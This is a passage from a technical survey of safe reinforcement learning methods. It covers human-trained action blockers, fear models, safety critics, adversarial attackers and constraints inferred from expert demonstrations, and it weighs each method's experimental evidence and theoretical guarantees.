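Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much this penalty can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is correct, and the best policy is in dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time, the average reward falls by no more than λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the reduction is at most 0.005 per step. The theorem doesn't limit the number of catastrophes.

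One test of the method used a toy game in which a player earns more the higher she stands on a hill, but falls off if she goes too far. An ordinary deep Q-network soon learned to stop in time, but later began always walking uphill. Agents with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Simply replaying past catastrophes more often did not improve on the ordinary network.

The choice of k also mattered. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, unsuccessful fear models signaled danger only five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it. Lipton and colleagues therefore set k to 20.

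In the Atari game Asteroids, the fear model raised scores and reduced the number of lives lost. In Seaquest, it raised scores but lives were lost at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been trading lives for points. A penalty allows that trade if the points are worth more than the penalty, whereas a block prevents it as long as the critic recognises the danger. The fear model must also learn from catastrophes that have happened, while the Blocker learns from ones that a human prevented.

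### Other agents and other layouts

The researchers trained the Pong Blocker on data from a single agent, then applied it to agents with other architectures and settings, to one with a different learning algorithm, and to one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe without preventing the agents from mastering Pong.

This is good evidence that the Blocker can transfer across agents, but the constraint was very simple. A paddle near the bottom of the screen looks the same whichever agent moved it there. In Road Runner, the Blocker failed even with the agent it was overseeing, once that agent reached an unfamiliar part of the screen.

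The forbidden zone stayed the same throughout the Pong tests, so they did not test transfer to a new rule. The Blocker receives a picture and an action but no statement of the rule. If the researchers had switched the ban to the top of the screen, it would have kept blocking moves towards the bottom until someone labelled new examples.

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested a blocking classifier on new layouts under the same rule. The agent had to cross a small grid without stepping on lava, and the classifier learned from the agent's accidents during training. On new grids, the classifier reduced the share of runs that ended in lava. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent reached the goal less often with the classifier than without it, possibly because of false positives.

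Kenton and colleagues also used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent that has jumped towards lava cannot save itself in mid-air. They trained several agents separately and combined them by voting on each action or averaging their preferences, without a blocking classifier. They found no significant reduction in catastrophes, and suspect that the delay between the fatal jump and the fall makes these catastrophes harder to avoid.

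### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

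The total was this low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with this agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. Training a Blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is already careful.

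A person also has to oversee the agent for longer when dangers are hard to reach. Montezuma's Revenge has ledges in many rooms, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing the agent would take a person at least a year. They conclude that their implementation would not scale to games like this, let alone to more complex environments.

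Blocking can make useful examples rarer. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and seldom went near the other two. The researchers estimated that it would take 70 hours to collect enough examples for all three barriers. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

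### Blockers with a model of the game

Another way to save labels is to have a planner choose the actions while the human watches. The planner uses a learned model to predict the result of each action. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) applies this method in a grid where the agent has to stay out of the water. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, the Blocker caught every dangerous action in a test set, while a Blocker trained on data from an ordinary agent caught 96%. Prakash and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner's more random exploration, which gave the Blocker a better range of examples.

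Both Blockers did worse in use than in the test. The ordinary agent entered the water 188 times during training without a Blocker and 157 times with one, so its Blocker prevented only about a sixth of these catastrophes, although it had caught 96% of dangerous actions in the test. The agent that began with the planner had 100 catastrophes without a Blocker and 22 with one, although its Blocker had missed nothing in the test.

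*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a learned model to extend blocking to catastrophes that are not locally avoidable. Before each action, the system simulates several steps of the agent's current policy, and a group of Blockers scores every predicted state. If any state looks too dangerous, a planner takes over.

They compared this with their own version of HIRL, which used the same Blockers but did not look ahead. HIRL worked well in a task where a puck had to avoid a barrier and could stop at once. In another version, where the puck needed about a dozen steps to brake from full speed, HIRL intervened too late and failed. The system that looked ahead had almost no catastrophes in either version. However, its users need to know roughly how far ahead it must look, because if the simulation is too short, the system also intervenes too late.

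Looking ahead also makes labelling easier. The overseer only had to mark contact with an obstacle, and the model predicted which actions would lead to contact. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, but labelling still took three to five hours per task. Xu and colleagues kept it that short by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle, and by withholding the penalty for collisions so that the agent did not learn to avoid them too soon.

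### Learned intervention since 2025

Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down so that the human could react in time, but slowing down a moving robot is often impossible. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) examines the labelling errors that occur when a person takes control late and it is hard to tell which earlier action was the mistake. One earlier method treats every state in a short window before the takeover as bad, which can penalise harmless actions too. The 2026 method tries to infer which actions led to the takeover, using some information about the person's reaction time.

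Other recent systems use a learned critic to decide when to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a network to predict when an expert would intervene. The network learns to give the agent's action a high score when it differs clearly from the expert's, and to give the expert's own action a low score. Training compares the expert with the current agent, so scores fall as the agent improves. The Blocker of Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, stayed fixed after training.

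In a driving simulator, a policy trained with 2,000 steps of expert involvement succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% to 62% for four earlier interactive methods. The experts were trained networks, so the experiment doesn't account for the delays and mistakes of real people. The system also sets its threshold differently, requesting help when a score is in the top 5% of scores for the agent's recorded states. This limits how often it requests help but isn't designed to catch every dangerous action.

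*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed intervention rules become unsuitable as a policy improves. Its robot-arm system trains a network on the task reward instead of training it to imitate human blocks. The network learns when to leave the policy in control and when to hand over to one of two automated helpers, with a small penalty for using them. The system also regularly makes the policy work unassisted, because the helpers' successes could otherwise hide how good the policy has become.

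Across five tasks, people controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under an earlier method that relies on a human operator. The average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for the earlier method. People or automated helpers were still in control for 56% of the steps, so the system mainly shifted routine corrections from people to software. People took over mostly early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states.

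## Safety critics for robots that learn new tasks

A robot often fails because of something it did many steps earlier. If a four-legged robot leans too far while running, it may take several more steps before it falls, and a person watching each action, as the Blocker's overseer did, would struggle to tell which one to stop. The fall itself is easy to recognise, and a *safety critic* learns from this signal to predict, for each state and action, whether a failure will follow.

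### From recorded falls to a prediction

Let I(s) be 1 if the robot has failed in state s, for instance because it is lying on the ground, and 0 otherwise. The critic's score for taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A failed state scores 1 and ends the run. Any other state scores γ times the average score of what comes next.

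Suppose γ is 0.9 and an action makes a fall certain two steps later. The state on the ground scores 1, the step before it scores 0.9, and the action scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the robot may only take actions that score 0.1 or less, it rejects this one. Only the fall needs a label, because the equation carries that label back through the earlier steps. In training, developers adjust the network until its score for each recorded step matches the right-hand side of the equation, computed with a slightly older copy of the network.

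The score combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. A 90% chance of falling at the next step scores 0.81, while a certain fall 22 steps ahead scores just under 0.1, so the critic allows the action. The critic also scores the actions that follow and may reject one of them before the fall, but that only helps if the robot still has a safe alternative by then.

### Learning where falls are cheap

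*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety critic trained on one task to make a policy more cautious as it learns another. The method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), has two phases.

*Pre-training* takes place where failures do little harm, such as in simulation or at low speed. The robot learns an easier version of its task while the critic learns from its failures. A bonus for varied behaviour exposes the policy to many kinds of danger. The policy favours allowed actions just below the critic's limit, because they provide the most information about where safe behaviour ends.

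The choice of training data affects how readily the critic rejects actions. Early in training the policy acts almost at random, so even a careful step is often followed by a fall. A critic trained on all these runs would rate the careful step as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it mainly on recent runs in which the critic was already blocking risky actions. The exception is the next action on the right-hand side of the equation, which they take from the unrestricted policy because a new critic rates most actions as likely to fail and would wrongly reject many safe ones.

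In *fine-tuning*, the robot starts the new task with the policy and the critic from pre-training. At each step it samples several actions, discards those the critic scores above the limit, and chooses among the rest according to their probability under the policy. If all of them score above the limit, it takes the one with the lowest score. Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalise the policy for proposing actions that the critic scores as risky.

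The default settings were a limit of 0.1 and a discount of 0.7. With these settings, even a fall that is sure to happen stays under the limit if it is seven or more steps away. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both numbers during pre-training because tuning them on the new task could cause the failures the critic is meant to prevent.

### What changed and what stayed the same

All the experiments were simulations. The formal set-up allows the reward, the physics and the starting positions to change between the phases, but the robot's possible states, its possible actions and the definition of a failure stay the same.

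| Task | Failure in both phases | Pre-training | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, faster | Falling | 0.3 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| Four-legged robot, more grip | Falling | Normal foot friction | 25% more friction |
| Five-fingered hand turning a cube | Dropping the cube | Quarter turn | Quarter turn plus an eighth |

In another task, an agent with unsteady movements had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits. It could cross a narrow bridge between them or take a longer route around both. Srinivasan and colleagues do not say how this task changed between the phases.

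The experiments compared SQRL with four earlier methods for safe learning and with the same learning algorithm trained in the same two phases but without a critic. In the navigation task, SQRL fell into the lava in about 1% of runs. The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to run faster, and about three times as often without the critic. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the version without a critic became better at the task.

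The critic also made learning faster and steadier. Without it, performance repeatedly collapsed when the policy took an unsafe action and the run ended early. But in the cube task, the critic was sometimes too cautious, which limited final performance. In an additional test with the four-legged robot, training the critic online raised the reward at the faster speed. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to less pessimistic predictions.

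Developers can adjust how cautious the agent is by changing the limit. In several trials of the navigation task, the agent consistently took the long route when the limit was 0.05 and walked between the pits when it was 0.2.

These experiments are good evidence for transfer only between similar tasks. They do not test transfer to a different agent, because the new policy starts as a copy of the one the critic was trained with. They also do not test transfer to a different safety rule, and a critic trained on falls cannot predict collisions with people.

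### What the guarantee requires

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure within the limit. The proof assumes that the critic's scores are exactly right, that every safe state offers a safe action, and that pre-training covered all the states and actions that occur in the new task. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since a robot running at 0.4 m/s may lean in ways it never did at 0.3 m/s. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the problem of unfamiliar states to future work.

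The proof also assumes that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the limit. This excludes cases where small risks build up over time. Suppose the robot has a 4.7% chance of falling at every step, whatever it does. With a discount of 0.7, the critic scores each action just under 0.1, so a limit of 0.1 would allow every action. Yet the robot would fall within 100 steps in about 99% of runs, so limiting each action's score to 0.1 does not limit failed runs to 10%.

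### Overestimating risk on purpose

Whereas SQRL's designers tried to keep their critic from becoming too pessimistic, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately made theirs pessimistic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. Their robot has no separate phase in which failures do little harm, so it has to behave safely while the critic is still learning. Underestimates of risk, like those Gao and colleagues measured in other cost critics, are especially dangerous here.

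The method adds a term to the critic's training loss:

½ · E_data[(Q − target)²] + α · (E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q]).

The target is the right-hand side of a safety equation like the one above. The added term lowers the scores of recorded actions and raises those of actions the current policy would choose. The weight α sets the strength of both effects.

Suppose an action makes up 10% of the recorded actions in some state, but the current policy chooses it 30% of the time. If the network can fit each action separately, the loss is smallest when the score equals the target plus α × (0.3/0.1 − 1). With α = 0.05, the score rises by 0.1, so an action with a true risk of 0.04 scores 0.14. The score falls slightly for an action that the policy chooses less often than before. The average adjustment over the policy's own choices is never negative, and it is largest where the policy differs most from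 the recorded actions.

The critic then restricts the robot in two ways. First, the robot samples up to 100 actions until it finds one that the critic scores below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest score. The threshold depends on how often the robot failed in the previous round. If it failed more often than the developers allow, the threshold drops below zero, and no action can pass because the scores are probabilities. Second, the critic's scores enter the policy's training through a Lagrange multiplier.

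### A bound that depends on the overestimate

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each update, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · M/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the failure probability the developers allow, and ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks with more data. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates risk, and δ limits how far one update may change the policy. M is the largest average difference that the new policy's actions make to the risk in any state, and it can be as high as 2.

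Even when δ is one millionth, the last term equals 28 with γ = 0.99 and M = 2, which is too large to be a useful bound on a probability. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate risk by 0.28 on average. The guarantee therefore depends on the overestimation, and the developers have to make α large enough to produce it.

If α is too large, though, the critic rates every action as dangerous and the robot stops moving. The cap of 100 samples keeps the robot moving, but it also allows actions that don't meet the proof's conditions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the guarantee fail early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

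Another theorem shows that if developers tighten χ in proportion to one over the square root of the training time, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Four times as much training then allows about twice as many failures. The total can't be zero, because the critic needs some failures to learn from.

The experiments used simulated agents that crossed mazes with traps, a robot arm that pushed a block, and a four-legged robot that learned to walk from a standing start. The method had failure rates up to 50% lower than earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better rewards. The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues and a method with several critics also eventually brought failures close to zero, but much later.

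Even with the failure limit χ set to 0, the robots had quite a few failures at first. Average failures dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 runs. Stricter limits reduced failures in every environment but made the reward rise more slowly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that, without further assumptions, the method will fail on tasks that are hard to solve at all, such as those where the robot can barely keep its balance.

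### Training an attacker to find the dangers

A critic can only learn about dangers that occur in its data, and a policy pursuing a task may rarely encounter some of them. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train an attacker first. In their method, AdvEx-RL, the attacker is a second agent in the same environment, rewarded for causing violations. Its critic estimates how much cost will follow each action.

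The attacker's critic then checks each action the robot's task policy proposes by estimating the cost that would follow if the attacker chose every later action. If the estimate is above a threshold, a separate safety policy takes over until the danger has passed.

The score therefore means something different from SQRL's. If a sure-footed robot walks beside a cliff, SQRL's critic gives a low score because this robot seldom falls, whereas the attacker's critic gives a high score because one bad step would send it over the edge. The attacker's estimate doesn't depend on how well the task policy behaves, which should make it easier to reuse with another policy. But it can block behaviour that is safe for a competent robot, so developers have to choose the threshold separately for each environment.

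The safety policy learns to act as differently as possible from the attacker, but a different action can also be unsafe. If the attacker has learned to jump into the pit on the left, for example, the policy could jump into the pit on the right. Rahman and colleagues therefore give the policy a second aim, to reach states where the attacker could do less damage. Their proof assumes that the attacker has explored enough to become optimal and that a safe neighbouring state is always within reach.

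Researchers compared AdvEx-RL with seven other methods, including SQRL, in three navigation environments. The other methods also behaved safely under normal conditions, but most became much less safe when the researchers replaced some of the agent's actions with random or harmful ones, or made the physics vary ten times as much as in training. AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75% in these tests, though the paper describes that figure as an average in one place and a minimum in another.

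The safety score measures how much of the maximum run length passes before the first violation, so an agent that always crashed three quarters of the way through would score 75%. The results are good evidence that AdvEx-RL delays violations under disturbance better than the alternatives, but they do not show that three quarters of its runs were free of violations.

*SAAC* (Flet-Berliac and Basu, 2022) also uses an attacker, but the agent learns against it while pursuing its task. The constraint enters only as a term in the agent's objective that pushes its policy away from the attacker's. The paper reports faster learning and fewer violations than both an ordinary learner and one designed to avoid risk. Adjusting the attacker makes it possible to pursue different aims, such as fewer failures during exploration or less variable results. Unlike AdvEx-RL, the method doesn't hand control to a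 separate safety policy, so its protection depends on what the agent has learned from the attacker.

### Reusing old policies under new rules

The critics described so far store a constraint in their weights, so a new constraint requires new training. *Successor features* avoid this for some constraints by counting what a policy does separately from judging whether that behaviour is acceptable. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts them to constrained problems.

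Each step has a list of features φ, which for a delivery van might record time on the pavement and time above the speed limit. The successor features ψ of an action are the expected discounted totals of φ if the van takes that action and then follows a known policy. A rule assigns a weight to each feature, and the cost of the action under that rule is the weighted sum of its successor features.

Suppose an action leads to an expected 0.5 seconds on the pavement and 3 seconds of speeding. Under a rule that counts only pavement time, the cost is 0.5. If the company switches to a rule that counts only speeding, the cost becomes 3 without any retraining. The same calculation gives the reward on a new task. The van then compares all its old policies and takes the action with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost.

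The multiplier λ usually has to change with the task. Feng and colleagues estimate it without further trial and error. They pick the old policy that is best at the current multiplier, check whether it meets the constraint, adjust the multiplier and repeat. The method works only if some mixture of the old policies satisfies the new constraint.

They also prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best policy, measured by reward and constraint together. The limit grows with the differences between the old and new tasks and with the errors in the multiplier and the estimated values. In a grid world and two robot simulations, their agents visited unsafe states less often than agents that reused policies without considering safety.

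This method transfers across rules, which SQRL does not attempt, but only to rules that the features can express. If no feature records the distance to pedestrians, no choice of weights will make the van keep away from them. The physics must also stay the same, so the method does not cover changes like the extra foot friction in SQRL's tests.

Developers can instead train an *instinct network* in advance and keep it fixed while the policy learns a new task. Its output directly corrects the policy's actions. The network needs no list of features, but developers cannot change the rule by changing a few weights. Bharadhwaj and colleagues place an early example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-Learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020), among methods that make the final policy safe without enforcing the constraint during training.

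### Self-play in traffic

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) combine attackers with Lagrange multipliers to fine-tune a self-driving car's motion planner, the network that decides where the car drives next. They start from a world model, a network that has learned from driving records to predict how other vehicles move. They turn it into an attacker by giving one or two vehicles in a scene a hostile role, such as cutting in or blocking the car, while the others drive normally.

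When two vehicles attack together, it can be unclear which one caused the trouble. Nie and colleagues replay the scene with one vehicle switched back to normal driving, and reward that vehicle's attack according to how much better the planner's car does without it. They then freeze the attacker and train the planner against it, comparing the planner with its original version under the same attack and giving extra weight to the worst results. A penalty discourages changes that would make the planner drive worse in normal traffic.

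A planner could learn to escape an attacker by breaking a different rule, such as by swerving off the road. To prevent this, each type of violation has a safety multiplier, which rises when violations under attack exceed a set limit. The total penalty stays bounded, and most of it goes to the constraint that the planner violates most. The second network supplies dangerous situations that are rare in ordinary driving records. It doesn't have to predict violations, as a critic would, because the simulation records them directly.

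On a test of difficult scenes, the planner's driving score, which covers collisions and progress among other things, rose from 77.45 to 80.05. On a set of rare interactions, it rose from 34.89 to 40.70. Scores in randomly chosen scenes rose by less than one point, so normal driving did not get worse. A planner based on hand-written rules still scored higher on the rare interactions, at 45.93.

Training on the average result instead of emphasising the worst results lowered the score on difficult scenes to 76.80, below that of the original planner. Training the attacker and the planner at the same time more than doubled the computing time, and one run in three failed. These comparisons kept the safety multipliers in place, so they do not show how much the multipliers contributed.

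The attacker also worked against planners it had not trained with. It lowered the original planner's score by 4.15 points and the scores of five unrelated planners by 1.25 to 3.03 points. The fine-tuned planner lost 3.14 points, so it was still vulnerable to the attacker it had trained against. Nie and colleagues caution that the attacks can be no more realistic than the world model that generates them, and that their method does not cover every scenario or guarantee safety.

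## Constraints inferred from demonstrations

The safety critics for robots learned from failures that a sensor or simulator could recognise, such as a fall. Other constraints are harder to recognise because nobody has written them down. For example, drivers slow down in heavy traffic and leave extra space behind lorries, but few could say exactly how much. Developers can instead record people who obey such a constraint and train a critic to infer it from what those people avoid.

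*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers constraints from demonstrations when the goal is already known. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anwar, Malik and colleagues start with a reward for the main task, a simulator, and demonstrations by experts who pursue the same reward under unknown constraints. If the experts pass up an easy reward, a constraint is a likely explanation.

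### The training loop

The critic is a network ζ that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A run's score is the product of its steps' scores, so a single forbidden step brings the run's score close to zero.

Each round begins with the policy. Developers train it to maximise the reward while keeping the expected cost, 1 − ζ, below a very small limit, using a Lagrange multiplier. They then record some of its runs, compare them with the demonstrations, and adjust the critic's weights in the direction

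average over demonstrations of ∇log ζ(τ) − average over the policy's runs of ∇log ζ(τ),

where τ is a run and ∇ is the gradient with respect to those weights. This raises the scores of what the experts do and lowers the scores of what the policy does. Where both behave alike, the two terms cancel, so the cost rises mainly for steps that only the policy takes. The next round trains the policy against the new cost.

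In one test, an agent had to cross a river by one of two bridges. The lower bridge was quicker, but a lion was on it. The reward did not account for the lion, so the first policy took the lower bridge, while the experts took the upper one. The critic learned to forbid the lower bridge, and the policy switched to the upper one. One demonstration was enough for the agent to match the experts.

In another test, the agent was supposed to sail clockwise around a track and earned points for landing on marked tiles. Without a constraint, it stepped back and forth on one tile and scored more than the experts, who sailed around the track. The experts never moved anticlockwise, so the critic learned to penalise the backward step that made this possible.

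Retraining the policy after every change to the critic is slow, so Anwar and colleagues adjust the critic several times using the same runs. They weight each run by its new score divided by its old one, so a run whose score has halved counts half as much. Without these weights, repeated adjustments either made training break down or led to a low reward.

### Generator and discriminator

The loop resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the policy is the generator, the critic is the discriminator and the demonstrations are the real examples. But the policy also has its own reward, and the developers want to keep the critic to reuse it.

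An ordinary discriminator can use any difference between the two sets of runs to tell them apart. If the policy walks slightly more clumsily than the experts, the discriminator may penalise its gait, even though no rule forbids clumsiness. Anwar and colleagues add a term to the critic's training that pulls its scores towards 1, so that it forbids as little as possible while still explaining the demonstrations. At its maximum strength, this term stopped the critic from forbidding anything.

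One baseline for these methods uses a discriminator D directly, training a policy to maximise the reward plus log D, with no Lagrange multiplier to raise the penalty. When D is 0.01, the penalty is 4.6, so a forbidden step that earns 10 is still worth taking. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues tested such a baseline in a small grid. It earned the highest rewards of all the methods but also broke the constraint most often.

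*Adversarial constraint learning* applies the same idea to structured prediction, where a network outputs a whole object, such as a path, instead of choosing actions. Suppose a network has to trace a thrown ball through an unlabelled video. A simulator can generate realistic paths without any video, and a discriminator can learn to distinguish them from the network's output. Training the network to fool the discriminator pushes it towards paths that obey gravity. However, a path can obey gravity and still belong to a different throw, so a discriminator that receives only paths cannot ensure that the output matches the video.

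### Forbidden or merely useless

Demonstrations often fit more than one constraint. For example, suppose a robot has to get from the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right. It moves one cell at a time, never diagonally, and loses one point per step. The direct route through the bottom middle cell takes two steps, but every expert goes through the middle row, which takes four. The experts also never enter the top middle cell, so their routes fit a constraint that forbids only the bottom middle cell as well as one that forbids both cells.

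The bottom middle cell is probably forbidden, because crossing it would have saved the experts two steps. The top middle cell may also be forbidden, or it may just be out of the way. A critic that forbids both cells fits the demonstrations as well as one that forbids only the bottom one, and both produce the same behaviour on this task.

The two critics lead to different routes when the robot has to get from the top left corner to the top right. With the stricter critic, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid the top middle cell, which is wasteful if that cell is harmless. With the more permissive critic, it goes straight through and falls if the cell is a stairwell.

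Anwar and colleagues assume that experts choose among the allowed runs with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a higher β means a more consistent expert. This assumption makes it possible to calculate how strongly demonstrations suggest a constraint. With β = 1, an expert free to choose between the direct route and the middle row would take the direct route 88% of the time, so the chance that ten such experts would all avoid it is less than one in a billion. A route through the top middle cell takes six steps. An expert free to choose between that route and the middle row would take the middle row 88% of the time, so the chance that ten such experts would all avoid the top is 28%. The ten demonstrations are therefore very strong evidence of a constraint on the direct route, but only weak evidence of one on the top middle cell.

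The term that pulls scores towards 1 favours the permissive critic, which is the more dangerous choice if the cell is a stairwell. Yet Anwar and colleagues found that their critic was usually too cautious, also forbidding steps close to the truly forbidden ones. Since errors can go either way, developers can't count on them being on the safe side.

Baert and colleagues point out that *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a single reward from demonstrations, does not separate forbidden states from allowed but unrewarding ones. A method that starts from a known reward and infers only the cost can separate them, but only for states that the reward encourages the policy to visit.

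### From an ant to other robots

A constraint that belongs to the environment, such as a speed limit, applies to every agent in it. To transfer such a constraint across agents, developers can give the critic only information that all the agents share. In an early test, Anwar and colleagues trained a critic on a simulated running robot that had to stay on one side of a wall, and gave the critic only the robot's position. They then used the critic to train a walking robot with a different body, which never broke the constraint during training. They attribute the lack of violations to the critic's excess caution.

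In later tests, a constraint learned from a simulated four-legged robot called an ant was applied to two other robots. One was an ant with two disabled legs. The other was a simple point robot, which had a different task as well as a different body. It earned its reward by circling its starting position at a distance of 10 units.

Only the agents trained with the inferred constraint reached expert level. Two simpler methods, one of them the discriminator baseline, also led to no violations, but their agents earned less reward than an agent trained without any constraint, apparently because their critics' constraints were far too broad. Violation counts alone would not have distinguished the three methods.

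Baert and colleagues repeated both transfers with their own method. It earned slightly more reward with slightly fewer violations than Anwar and colleagues' method. It did much better on both measures than the discriminator baseline and a third method, which treats the constraint as uncertain. Their tests ended a run at the first violation, so violations also reduced the reward. Both papers report results for the ant transfers only as graphs, without numerical values.

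Baert and colleagues' method differs in how it treats chance. The formula exp(β × reward) applies to whole runs, as if the expert had chosen everything that happened in them. But if wind can push a robot off course, some runs result from luck. Baert and colleagues measure only the randomness in the expert's choice of action at each state, known as *causal entropy*. In their grid, the method's advantage grew as they made more moves random. The ant simulations contain no such randomness, which may explain why the improvement there was small.

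In a driving simulation based on recordings from German motorways, where other cars behave unpredictably, the method beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Some violations remained because some scenes began with the car already going too fast or too close to another car. Even an expert trained with the true constraint failed to avoid these violations.

The ant results are good evidence for transfer across agents, but like the Pong tests of Saunders and colleagues, they cover only one simple kind of constraint. Baert and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks mostly use constraints on location and that their agents still often perform worse than the experts. Those experts were policies trained with the true constraint, so the tests do not show how well the methods would work with the inconsistent behaviour of real people.

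### Separating the constraint from the task

Even the reward may be unknown. A waiter carrying a tray could not easily state the reward for doing it well. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer both parts at once. They assume that the expert's total reward is a sum,

r = r_task + r_constraint,

and they limit r_task to functions of a few features that developers choose by hand. For the tray, these features are its position and that of the goal. The method looks for the task reward that explains as much of the expert's behaviour as possible, and treats the remainder as the constraint. The expert's care to keep the tray level cannot be explained by position, so it ends up in the remainder. On a new task, developers keep r_constraint and replace r_task.

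In simulation, the robot had to carry an object without letting it tilt by more than 15°. It learned the constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then had to carry other objects between new positions. Jang and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the robot reached the goal without violating the constraint. Their method succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs. With new objects, they report a lead of up to 72% over the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues. The older method did much better when the object and positions resembled those in the demonstrations, which suggests that its critic had learned parts of the original task.

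A direct measurement in a simple reaching task supports this explanation. The constraint that Jang and colleagues inferred had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the constraints from the other methods correlated strongly with it. Jang and colleagues' method also worked on a real robot arm, which learned with a bar and then carried a T-shaped object.

However, the separation depends on which features developers assign to the task. If they included the object's tilt, the method could treat keeping the object level as part of the task and discard that requirement when the task changed. The cost limit is also sensitive to mistakes. Jang and colleagues set it at the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations, so one careless step by an expert can loosen the constraint on every later task.

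Demonstrations of several tasks provide another way to narrow the ambiguity. In the grid, a second set of experts who travel from the top left to the top right would reveal whether the top middle cell is forbidden, because they would have a reason to enter it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a game, which Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, summarise. In each round, developers train a separate policy for every task under the current constraint. They then choose the constraint c that maximises

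average over tasks of [cost of the learned policy under c − cost of the expert under c].

The comparison includes policies from earlier rounds, so a violation still counts after the latest policy has stopped committing it. A rule gains support from each task on which the experts give up a reward to obey it, so a rule shared across tasks gains more than one that explains the experts' detours on only one task. But if no task gives anyone a reason to enter a cell, whether that cell is forbidden remains unknown.

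These methods judge each step separately, so they cannot express rules about order, such as requiring a nurse to wash her hands before touching a patient. *ILCL* (2025) instead infers logical constraints from demonstrations that follow rules over time. It tests transfer on three tasks by training new policies under the learned constraints in 18 newly generated environments.

### When the robot moves differently

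Even with plenty of tasks, the critic may learn something other than the rule the expert had in mind. Suppose an expert lorry driver must not hit a tree. At 10 metres per second, the lorry needs 25 metres to stop, so she never heads for the tree at that speed when she is closer than 25 metres. A critic that learns from her driving will forbid the states she avoids, including those in which the lorry has not hit anything yet.

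Qadri and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The inferred constraint covers every state from which failure is inevitable, a set that control engineers call the *backward reachable tube*. An expert who avoids failure must avoid this whole set, so no number of safe demonstrations can distinguish a rule against hitting the tree from a rule against being unable to stop. The proof assumes that experts visit every state from which they can stay safe, so any state they never visit must be unsafe. This assumption removes the problem of the top middle cell.

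Qadri and colleagues tested the result with the multi-task game and a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version of the car could turn and change speed sharply, and the other was more sluggish. They ran the game on about 200 demonstrations of each version, and the inferred forbidden area was larger for the sluggish car. Both areas roughly matched the ones they calculated from the equations of motion. They attribute the errors to having too few demonstrations in some parts of the space.

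A constraint may therefore transfer well in one direction and badly in the other. If a car that can stop within 10 metres is given the lorry's constraint, it has to slow down 15 metres earlier than necessary, which is safe but inefficient and could make some tasks impossible. If the lorry is given the car's constraint, training can still produce the right behaviour, because the lorry has to brake at 25 metres to avoid entering the car's forbidden zone later. But a critic that only blocks single actions at the edge of that zone would intervene too late for the lorry.

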